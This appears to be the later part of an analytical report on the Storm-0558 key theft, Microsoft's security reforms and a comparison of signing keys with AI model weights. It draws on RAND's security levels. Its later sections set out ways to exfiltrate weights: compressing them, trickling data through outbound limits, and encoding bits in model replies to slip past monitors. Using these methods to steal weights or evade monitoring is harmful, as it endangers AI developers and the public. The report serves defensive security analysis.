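To replace a signing key safely, a company must publish the new public key, wait until every service has it, and only then start signing with the new private key. It must keep the old key available until the last token signed with it has expired. With monthly rotation, staff would have to do this more than 80 times in seven years, and skipping a wait could lock users out each time. The Board therefore recommended automating the work and monitoring the automation.

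### Giving each customer a separate key

If Microsoft had used a different key for each organisation, Storm-0558 would have needed 22 keys to read mail at 22 organisations. The hackers in the SolarWinds campaign did need a separate key for each organisation.

A cloud company that gives each customer a separate key has to create, store and rotate all of those keys, and its services have to find the right one each time. Separate keys protect customers much better if an intruder who reaches one can't reach the rest. Each of RSA's seeds worked for only one fob, but RSA stored copies of them together, so the intruders could take them in bulk.

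### Checking that the company issued the token

A forged token works only if the service doesn't check whether the login system issued it. A company can add that check by giving each token a unique number and recording it in a database. The mail service then verifies the signature and looks up the number. A thief with the signing key can make a valid signature, but the lookup fails because the key doesn't let him add a record to the database.

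This would have made the 2016 key almost useless against Exchange Online. The record should also name the user, because otherwise a forger could log in to his own account and copy the number from a genuine token. The method requires an extra lookup whenever someone presents a token, and if the database fails, users may not be able to read their mail. The Board also acknowledged that the method doesn't work for outside services that rely on a cloud company's login system. Other companies' websites with a "Login with Microsoft" button would therefore remain exposed to forged tokens.

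A cheaper method is a hidden mark, which some cloud companies already put in their tokens. The mark could be a serial number whose last digits follow a secret rule. The Board recommended it only as an early warning because a forger may work out the rule.

These checks protect only the services that perform them. In 2023 Microsoft's services used several different pieces of software to check tokens, which made mistakes more likely and repairs slower. The Board wanted each cloud company to use the same software across all its services. However, a flaw in shared software affects every service at once.

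### Tying a token to one device or request

Microsoft's tokens were bearer tokens, which anyone holding a copy can use. The Board recommended binding tokens to a particular session or request. In one method, called DPoP, the user's device makes a key pair, and the login system ties the token to the public key. The device then signs each request with the private key, so a thief who has copied only the token cannot use it.

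Binding tokens to a key pair would have made it harder for Storm-0558 to enter Microsoft's network in 2021 with a token copied from an engineer's laptop. It is much less effective against attackers with a stolen signing key, because they can create their own key pair and put its public key in the forged token.

The Board nevertheless wrote that every design on its list would have helped to prevent, limit or detect the 2023 intrusion. Binding would have helped mostly indirectly, because investigators could have ruled out their first theory, that the group was using copied tokens, much sooner.

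### What Google, Amazon and Oracle built

Google redesigned its login system after the Aurora attackers broke into the company in 2009. It told the Board that, where possible, it now records tokens in a database and rotates keys automatically. It also made tokens without a record expire sooner. A key has to stay on the public list until the last token signed with it expires, so shorter-lived tokens let Google retire its keys sooner.

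Google also stopped trusting computers just because they were on its internal network, and protected its login systems with physical security keys. These changes would make it harder for an intruder to reach a signing key.

Amazon's cloud authenticates many requests with signatures instead of tokens. Each of a customer's users or roles has its own secret key. The customer's software uses this key to calculate a temporary signing key, which is good for one day, one region and one Amazon service, and signs the request with that. It never sends the secret key to Amazon. Because the signature covers the contents of the request, someone who intercepts a request to open one file can at most repeat it, and can't change it to open another file.

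This design removes the single signing key, but Amazon must still protect a store of secrets, because it can check a customer's signature only if it has the customer's secret or a key calculated from it. A thief who stole the whole store could impersonate many customers, much as someone with RSA's seeds could imitate many fobs.

Oracle gives each customer organisation its own key pair. The customer signs every request with the private key and sends it over an encrypted connection. Oracle needs only the public key to check the signature. A thief who copied Oracle's list of public keys couldn't use it to sign requests, though he might add his own key if he could alter the list.

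These examples show that the designs are feasible, but not that Microsoft could easily have copied all of them. Amazon's and Oracle's methods are best suited to software that sends requests to a cloud service. They are harder to apply to a person who opens webmail in a browser on a borrowed computer. Google is the fairest comparison because it also runs webmail for both consumers and companies. It had been working on the problem since Aurora, but it still qualified its two most relevant changes with "as much as possible" and "where possible".

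### What Microsoft has changed

Microsoft announced its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, five months before the government published the Board's report. SecurityWeek reported that the company planned to move its signing keys into HSMs and a protected computing system that would keep them encrypted even during use.

According to Microsoft's *September 2024 progress report* (2024), the company had finished the HSM storage for its consumer and business login systems in its public and US government clouds. The HSM service generated, stored and automatically rotated the keys. Microsoft did not say how often it rotated them, so it is unclear whether it met the Board's suggestion of about once a month.

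Microsoft then began moving the signing service itself to confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor encrypts so that other software on the same computer can't read it. In *Securing our future* (April 2025), Microsoft announced that it had moved the consumer service and was moving the business service. By November, it had moved about 95% of the machines that sign business tokens.

| | September 2024 | April 2025 | November 2025 |
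|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer signing system | Keys in HSMs, automatic rotation | Moved to confidential machines | No new figure |
| Business signing system | Keys in HSMs, automatic rotation | Move under way | About 95% of machines moved |
| Business-system tokens for Microsoft's own applications checked by standard software | Over 73% | 90% | Over 94% |
| Full-time engineers, or equivalent | 34,000 | 34,000 for 11 months | 35,000 |

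The use of confidential machines suggests that some signing takes place outside the HSMs and that the HSMs release keys only to protected computers. That would be close to the compromise the Board proposed for very large systems. In April 2025 Microsoft said the changes helped block the methods it suspected Storm-0558 had used. It could not be more definite because it still did not know how the group had got the key.

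Microsoft's progress on detecting forgeries is harder to judge. By September 2024 it had started using hidden marks to detect forged tokens, but only in "limited adoption". It was also extending what it called asynchronous validation, according to The Stack's *Microsoft starts rotating keys again, continues sweeping security overhaul*. The term suggests that Microsoft checks some tokens after accepting them, which would reveal a forgery, but perhaps not before the thief had read some mail.

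In November 2025 Microsoft claimed "high coverage for critical tokens" in checking tokens against records, without giving a percentage. It had divided up the scope of "many key types", but did not say whether any customer had its own key. These two controls would most reduce what a thief could do with a stolen key, so the lack of figures matters more here than for other parts of the programme.

Microsoft also set a minimum of two years for keeping security logs. When it discovered the theft in late June 2023, two years of logs would have gone back only to late June 2021, missing more than half of the period in which Storm-0558 may have been in its network. The Board recommended keeping such logs for as long as a key is in use and for at least two years after it expires. Microsoft's minimum almost meets this standard for a key that lasts a month.

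The initiative has 28 objectives, most of which have nothing to do with signing keys. Microsoft's *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) lists five as nearing completion and 12 as having made significant progress. The summary of Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three as having reached their target, without identifying them, three as nearly complete and 12 as having made significant progress. If the total is still 28, the other ten had not reached any of these stages after more than two and a half years.

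Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), the blog post that accompanied the July report, announces a faster move to cryptography that should resist quantum computers, with a goal of 2029 for critical products and services. This move covers a risk that the HSMs do not, because isolated storage can't protect a private key that someone can calculate from the public key. The post gives no new figures for signing keys.

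### What the programmes cost

Microsoft has published no total cost for the initiative. *Securing our future* (2025), its November update, gives only one dollar figure, $17 million in awards to encourage people to report security flaws responsibly. The engineers probably cost far more. The equivalent of 34,000 people working for 11 months is about 31,000 years of work, which would cost about $6.2 billion at an assumed $200,000 per year.

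This estimate probably far overstates the extra spending. Microsoft has not said how much of the work its engineers would have done anyway, or how many of them worked on signing keys. Much of the work went into tasks such as deleting unused accounts and changing how employees log in. The Board described Google's, Amazon's and Oracle's designs without giving any costs, so there is no public basis for comparing what the companies spent.

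Microsoft calls the initiative the largest cybersecurity engineering project in history. The technology site Thurrott rejected that claim in *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report*, noting that Microsoft had halted development of its main software for a security campaign 22 years earlier but did not do so this time. The Board had asked Microsoft to consider giving new features lower priority until security had improved substantially. The number of people assigned to security doesn't show whether managers did this, because a company can assign thousands and still release new products on schedule.

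### How far outsiders can check

Almost all the evidence of Microsoft's progress comes from Microsoft. Practical 365's *Practical Protection* called it "difficult to say from the outside" whether the initiative was working. It also noted that Microsoft had promised quarterly reports. The company published four between September 2024 and July 2026, rather than the eight a quarterly schedule would have produced. TechTarget's *Microsoft SFI progress report elicits cautious optimism* described a somewhat warmer reception for the first report.

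Outsiders can check a few of Microsoft's security measures. The company released the software inside its new server modules, along with an independent audit report, but neither covers the login system. As the Board had recommended, it also began publishing serious flaws in its cloud services even when customers don't need to act. Of the 1,096 security flaws it published from January to November 2025, 53 were of this kind. Under the old practice, customers might never have heard of a flaw like the one in Exchange Online.

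Later intrusions only partly test whether the initiative works. In January 2024, Microsoft disclosed that Russian hackers had read senior employees' email after getting in through an old test account without multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. The initiative was then only about two months old, so the intrusion is better evidence of problems that predated it than of its results. By April 2025, Microsoft had removed 6.3 million tenants, the separate areas of its cloud that contain such accounts.

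Microsoft's new storage for its login keys could not protect the machine keys stolen later, in the SharePoint attacks of July 2025, because those keys were on customers' own servers.

### The government's part

The Board's main proposal for independent checking was that CISA ask the major cloud companies every year which of the recommended practices they had adopted. CISA would publish the answers and name any company that refused to provide them. The review would still have relied partly on the companies' own statements, but CISA would have asked Microsoft and its competitors the same questions. It is unclear whether CISA has carried out such a review.

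The Board also found that the rules for selling cloud services to the government did not consistently require sound management of keys or tokens, so a company could meet them and still have serious weaknesses in its login system. It asked NIST to add protections for cloud logins to SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. NIST issued draft guidance on managing keys in 2025, but in a separate publication, SP 800-57. The Board recommended that FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, re-examine older approvals and hold special reviews after serious incidents.

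The Board wanted every cloud company to record all access to customers' business data, including access by its own staff, and to give customers at least six months of these records at no extra charge. Of the Board's recommendations, this one had the most direct benefit for customers. When Microsoft notified the Commerce Department on 23 June 2023, six months of records would have gone back to December 2022, and the department could have seen for itself what the group had opened. Shortly before the Board reported, Microsoft began offering detailed logs without requiring a paid package.

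Microsoft has since made six months of "appropriate logs" one of its objectives. In November 2025, just over 72% of its services fully complied with its standard log format. The Board expected that many customers would still have to pay for help analyzing free logs.

On 20 January 2025, the first day of President Trump's second term, the Department of Homeland Security removed everyone on its advisory committees, including the Board, according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*. The acting secretary, Benjamine Huffman, wrote that the department was committed to "eliminating the misuse of resources". SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board* noted that some observers had considered the Board one of CISA's few bright spots.

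In *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025), a critic who had served on or worked with two of the department's other committees called the dismissals purely political. He predicted that the new committees would tell the administration what it wanted to hear. The dismissals covered every advisory committee in the department, so they are not evidence that anyone objected to the Microsoft report in particular.

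Four Democratic senators asked the homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, to revive the Board, according to MeriTalk. The Office of Senator Warner (2025) announced their letter on 30 May. It is unclear whether the Board had new members by late 2026. Its recommendations still stood after the dismissals, but the Board had never had the power to enforce them, and without members it could not check whether Microsoft or its competitors had carried them out.

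## How far a model's weights resemble a stolen key

The weights of an AI model are the file of numbers that training produces. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. Like a signing key, the file is a digital secret that a thief can copy while the owner still has it. The Cyber Safety Review Board compared a cloud provider's signing keys to crown jewels, and the best-known study on protecting model weights also calls the weights crown jewels.

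### RAND's security levels

RAND, an American research organisation, published *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) to help AI companies and governments agree on how much security a model needs. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from governments, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights.

RAND defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 most professional hackers who make only a moderate effort. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. Level 4 should stop the standard operations of the leading intelligence services, and level 5 the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities. RAND judged that nobody could reach level 5 in 2024. It also thought that standard products and practices could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and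 capable state.

RAND generally included a method of attack only if it could find a real case of it. Several of these cases involve keys, including the break-in at DigiNotar, the tokens forged in the SolarWinds campaign and repeated thefts of Microsoft's code-signing keys. One incident shows that a method can work, but not how often it does. RAND treats a stolen key mainly as a step towards the weights, since a key might decrypt them or let a thief log in as an employee, and does not claim that losing the weights would be like losing a key.

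### Where the laboratories stand

In May 2025 Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls alongside its model Claude Opus 4. One requires two people to authorise access to the weights, according to Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections*. The controls are aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state, which roughly matches RAND's level 3.

In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both at or below that level, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the rating to two unnamed people, so outsiders can't check it. But Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said openly that neither was fully at level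 3. Anthropic had acknowledged in an August risk report that its measures were not enough against government hackers using advanced techniques. Lisa Thiergart's undated talk *Security* put most leading laboratories between levels 2 and 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4.

There appears to be no public report of a state stealing a leading model's weights. RAND counts one or two cases of such a model leaking irreversibly, citing models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Meta had given its model to outside researchers before somebody posted it online.

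In the most serious recent case at a laboratory, the US Department of Justice announced charges in October 2026 against an OpenAI engineer accused of planting a recording device (*Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI had found the device behind a television in an executive conference room (Tucker, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*, 2026). The company said it had no indication that he had taken weights, and the charge concerns intercepted conversations. His trial is due to start on 20 January (Constantin, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*, 2026).

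Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs there and that it expected more such applications. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) quotes this warning and reports that Meta keeps other employees out of its Superintelligence Lab's building.

### The properties compared

| | Signing key | Weights of a leading model |
|---|---|---|
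| Size | A few hundred bytes | Terabytes |
| Working copies | One protected store may be enough | A copy wherever the model runs |
| Use by the owner | A short calculation for each signature | Calculations with much of the file for every word |
| Can the owner cancel it? | Yes, once services stop trusting it | No |
| Does using it expose the thief? | It can, because he must contact a service | Not if he runs the model privately |
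| What else the thief needs | A service that accepts the key | Many AI chips and the model's design |
| How long it stays useful | Until services stop accepting it | Until equally good models are easy to get |

The two differ most in size, which favours the owner of the weights, and in what happens after a theft, which favours the thief.

### What the size of the file buys

Over a connection that carries 100 megabits a second, a 256-byte key takes about 20 microseconds to leave a network. The seeds of all 40 million SecurID fobs would take 51 seconds, and a one-terabyte file of model weights would take about 22 hours.

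Nobody can interrupt the theft of a key that takes 20 microseconds to transfer, whereas a terabyte of weights that takes 22 hours gives the owner time to notice. But data centres usually have much faster connections than these times assume. At 10 gigabits a second, the terabyte takes 13 minutes, so the size of the file helps only if the owner deliberately limits outgoing traffic.

In 2025, Anthropic introduced limits on the flow of data out of the systems that hold its models' weights, and called them preliminary. Its security systems can block a transfer that uses unusually high bandwidth. Anthropic hopes eventually to make the limits so low that even an intruder who controlled much of its network would struggle to finish copying the weights before being noticed.

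A limit on outgoing data works even if the owner doesn't know how the thief got in. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes through its network. Microsoft had to investigate 46 hypotheses about its stolen key. A company that reliably metered its outgoing traffic could at least rule out theft of a model's entire weights file over the network if less data had left than the file contains.

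An interrupted theft of weights is also less useful to the thief than an interrupted theft of keys. A thief with half of RSA's seeds could still have imitated half of the fobs, but half of a model's weights probably wouldn't make a working model. RAND treats the usefulness of partial weights as an open question.

The main difficulty with limiting outbound data is that answers to customers leave by the same route as stolen weights would. If a service writes 100 billion words a day, at six bytes a word, it sends out 600 gigabytes a day. A limit high enough to allow that would let an intruder who took over the connection remove a terabyte in 40 hours.

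*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests compressing the answers, because text usually shrinks much more than weights do. If the text shrinks tenfold, the company can lower the limit to 60 gigabytes a day. The theft then takes almost 17 days, even if the thief uses the whole allowance. Customers would notice that on the first day, because none of them would get an answer. The paper also proposes that the most capable models give only very short answers to a weaker model, which then writes the full reply.

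RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought they would be extremely useful and cause customers little trouble, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely harm legitimate use.

### Ways around the limits

A thief can compress the weights before sending them. If the owner stores each weight in two bytes, the thief can round it to half a byte, often with little loss of quality, which shrinks a terabyte to 250 gigabytes. Sending that at 100 megabits a second takes under six hours. The thief can probably compress the weights further than the owner would, because he doesn't mind if the file takes days to unpack. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) warns that this makes theft more feasible. Besides limits on outgoing data, it considers making weights harder to compress and adding watermarks that would identify a stolen copy.

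A patient thief can also stay below the limit. If he hides his data in 1% of the 60 gigabytes a day, he removes 600 megabytes daily and needs about 14 months to take the compressed file. He could hide it in the model's own replies, where the choice between two synonyms could stand for a one or a zero. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking for this by having a trusted computer repeat some of the requests and flag replies that the model should not have produced. The paper also recommends that a server send only answers to incoming requests, so that an intruder can't start a transfer from inside.

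Limits on network transfers don't stop someone from physically carrying a copy out, and a terabyte fits on a memory card smaller than a postage stamp. An insider who can approve exceptions to the limits may not need the card. Companies need exceptions because they have to send new models to other data centres, and these legitimate transfers are as large as a theft would be.

RAND's level 4 therefore calls for limits built into hardware. At level 5, weights that aren't serving customers stay on an isolated network, under rules that prevent even authorised staff from taking large amounts of data out of the room. But one of RAND's experts said that classified networks meant to have no outside connection had about 300 unintended communication events a year.

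Limits on outgoing data also do not protect the methods that a laboratory uses to build its models. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report, explain that weights can sit on a few secured servers, while knowledge of these methods is spread across code, documents and people's heads and can leak in a conversation. In this respect the methods resemble a key more than the weights do. The microphone at OpenAI could have picked up somebody explaining how to train a model, though not a terabyte of weights.

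### Copies, and a leak that keys don't have

A company can keep a signing key in a hardware security module because each signature requires only a short calculation. A model uses much of its weights file for every word it generates, so the weights have to be in the fast memory of AI chips wherever the model runs. No ordinary module can hold a terabyte of weights or calculate fast enough to run the model. RAND recommended developing similar devices for AI. In the nearer term, its experts favoured confidential computing, the memory encryption that Microsoft later adopted for its token signing, but in mid-2024 RAND considered it not yet ready to protect weights.

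Copies may also survive in backups, in snapshots saved during training and in files that a researcher meant to delete, and a thief needs only the least protected one. Stray weights should be easier to find than the SIM keys in engineers' emails were, since a terabyte file is too large to email and conspicuous on a disk. RAND's experts disagreed more about limiting staff access than about controlling copies. Some insisted that at most a few dozen employees should have access to the weights, while others thought such a drastic cut unnecessary or impractical.

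Encryption protects copies of the weights that aren't in use, but it creates another small secret, the decryption key. RAND notes that a thief might pick up such a key from the faint electrical or acoustic signals that computers give off, though this method is generally too slow to steal the weights themselves. The thief would still need the encrypted file, just as RSA's intruders needed both the container of seeds and its key.

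With a sound signature scheme, an outsider cannot work out the key from any number of signatures. A model's answers reveal more because an outsider can train another model on them, a technique called distillation. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of doing this through millions of requests to American models. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew. The firms did not obtain the original weights, but according to the agencies they saved considerable time and money. Perfect security for the weights would therefore protect only part of a model's value.

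Master secrets have leaked in a similar way at least once. RAND points out that the original algorithm in GSM phones was supposed to hide the SIM's key, but an attacker could extract the key by querying the card repeatedly.

### After the theft

Microsoft completely blocked the 2016 key about a week after discovering the theft, which made it useless to Storm-0558. The owner of stolen weights can't revoke them this way, because the thief can run the model on their own computers without any other system having to trust it. Training a new model doesn't disable the old one either. In this respect, stolen weights are more like the 60,000 State Department emails that Storm-0558 took than the key it used to get them.

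Most of the controls the Review Board recommended are little help with weights. Rotation, separate keys for each customer and records of issued tokens all limit what a stolen key can open. A thief can run a stolen model without permission from any service, so the owner has to focus almost entirely on preventing the theft.

Some stolen keys also do lasting damage. A stolen SIM key still decrypts calls the thief recorded before the phone company replaced the card. RAND gives the example of DVD copy protection, which became permanently useless after its decryption key leaked.

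Using the weights need not expose the thief either. Storm-0558 had to send its forged tokens to Microsoft's servers, so it risked discovery each time and had reason to choose its targets carefully. Someone running a stolen model privately has no such reason to hold back, and can also run it without the owner's safeguards against misuse. A watermark might identify the model if the thief offered it to the public, but an intelligence service could keep it to itself.

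According to RAND, a thief who has a model's weights also needs computing power and the model's architecture, which he might be able to infer from the weights. RAND cites an estimate of less than half a cent for processing a thousand word fragments, or less than $7 for a million words. Almost anyone could therefore afford small-scale use, but using a large model as intensively as its owner does would require a great many chips. A thief with RSA's seeds, by contrast, needed hardly any computing power but had to obtain a user name and PIN for every victim.

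The commercial value of stolen weights falls quickly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that from 2012 to 2023 the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. RAND cites an estimate of nearly $200 million for training Google's Gemini Ultra. If costs fell at the same rate, a rival could train an equally good model for about $25 million two years later. A thief who kept the weights for two years, as Storm-0558 may have kept its key, would have lost most of the head start.

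However, the model itself doesn't get worse. If it can find software flaws, it will still be able to two years later, though software makers may have fixed many of those flaws. A thief with the weights of OpenAI's or Anthropic's unreleased models might even be able to rediscover the code-breaking methods the two companies have withheld, and use them to calculate keys he couldn't otherwise steal.

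### If even specialists lose their secrets

The history of key thefts supports very different estimates of the cost of protecting weights. The pessimistic case starts with the victims. RSA and Bit9 sold security, DigiNotar vouched for websites, and Microsoft ran email for the US government. Each had strong reason to guard the secret its customers relied on, and each lost the secret or control of it. RAND adds that both the NSA and the CIA have lost control of their hacking tools. A young, fast-growing AI company racing its competitors seems unlikely to do better.

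If this is right, anything much below level 5 mainly protects weights from criminals and less determined states. Level 5 requires eight independent layers of security, isolated networks, hardware that nobody had developed when RAND wrote its report, and probably help from national security agencies. Rosen told the Financial Times that better protection would mean isolating systems and restricting employees' access, and Mehta notes that this could delay new models. The slower work may be a greater burden than the price of the equipment. A company unwilling to accept these burdens would have to assume that a state can get its weights, and decide which models to train accordingly.

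None of these companies is known to have had anything close to level 5 security, so their losses don't show that security at that level would fail. Some of RAND's experts thought its level 3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation.

### If the faults were ordinary

DigiNotar ran outdated web servers. Bit9 had not installed its own product on some of its computers, and Microsoft had not retired an overdue key. The attack on RSA involved an email with a spreadsheet attached. Fixing these faults required no new inventions, and most of the remedies belong to RAND's first three security levels. Experts disagreed about levels 4 and 5, but they agreed overwhelmingly that sound basic infrastructure mattered.

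Protecting weights would then be fairly cheap. A company would update its software promptly, keep few copies of the weights, require two people to approve access and keep good logs. Anthropic says many of its controls follow practices already established by other security-conscious organisations. There also seems to be room for cheap improvements. In September 2026, researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). Breaking into a company does not in itself give an attacker access to its weights, but it is usually the first step.

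However, attackers tend to use the easiest method that works, so the known thefts don't show what the same attackers could have done against a better-defended company. The makers of Stuxnet used at least four previously unreported software flaws. A state that can't get in through an outdated server may turn to flaws like these, or to bribery. The theft of Microsoft's key also can't be attributed to an ordinary fault, because nobody knows how it happened.

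### If successful defences are invisible

Any list of thefts leaves out most successful defenses, because a company that keeps its keys safe for ten years doesn't make the news. Lockheed's statement that it had stopped an attack attracted attention partly because of the theft from RSA. GCHQ's program found no keys from two Pakistani phone companies, possibly because they had adopted safer methods, and the public knows this only because Snowden leaked the report.

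Suppose 200 companies held master secrets for ten years and the public learned of eight thefts, each from a different company. The risk for each company would be 4% over the decade, which is much less alarming than eight detailed accounts of failure. If weights are similar, existing security already works fairly well. A company could then improve it one measure at a time, judging each by its cost and how much it lowers the risk, without having to reach level 5 first.

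But successful thefts can stay hidden too. Gemalto learned the purpose of the 2010 attacks from a journalist, almost five years later. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of major state operations they knew of had never become public. If the public hears of only one theft in ten, the eight thefts in the example become 80 and the risk rises to 40%. Nobody outside the intelligence services knows how many thefts stay secret, and even they may not know how many attempts failed.

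Even the lower figure, 4%, may be too high a risk for weights. RSA set aside at least $81 million after its theft, replaced many of its fobs and went on growing, so it could tolerate a 4% risk of such a loss. But the owner of stolen weights can't make the thief's copy useless by replacing them, and the harm may fall mostly on people who were never its customers.
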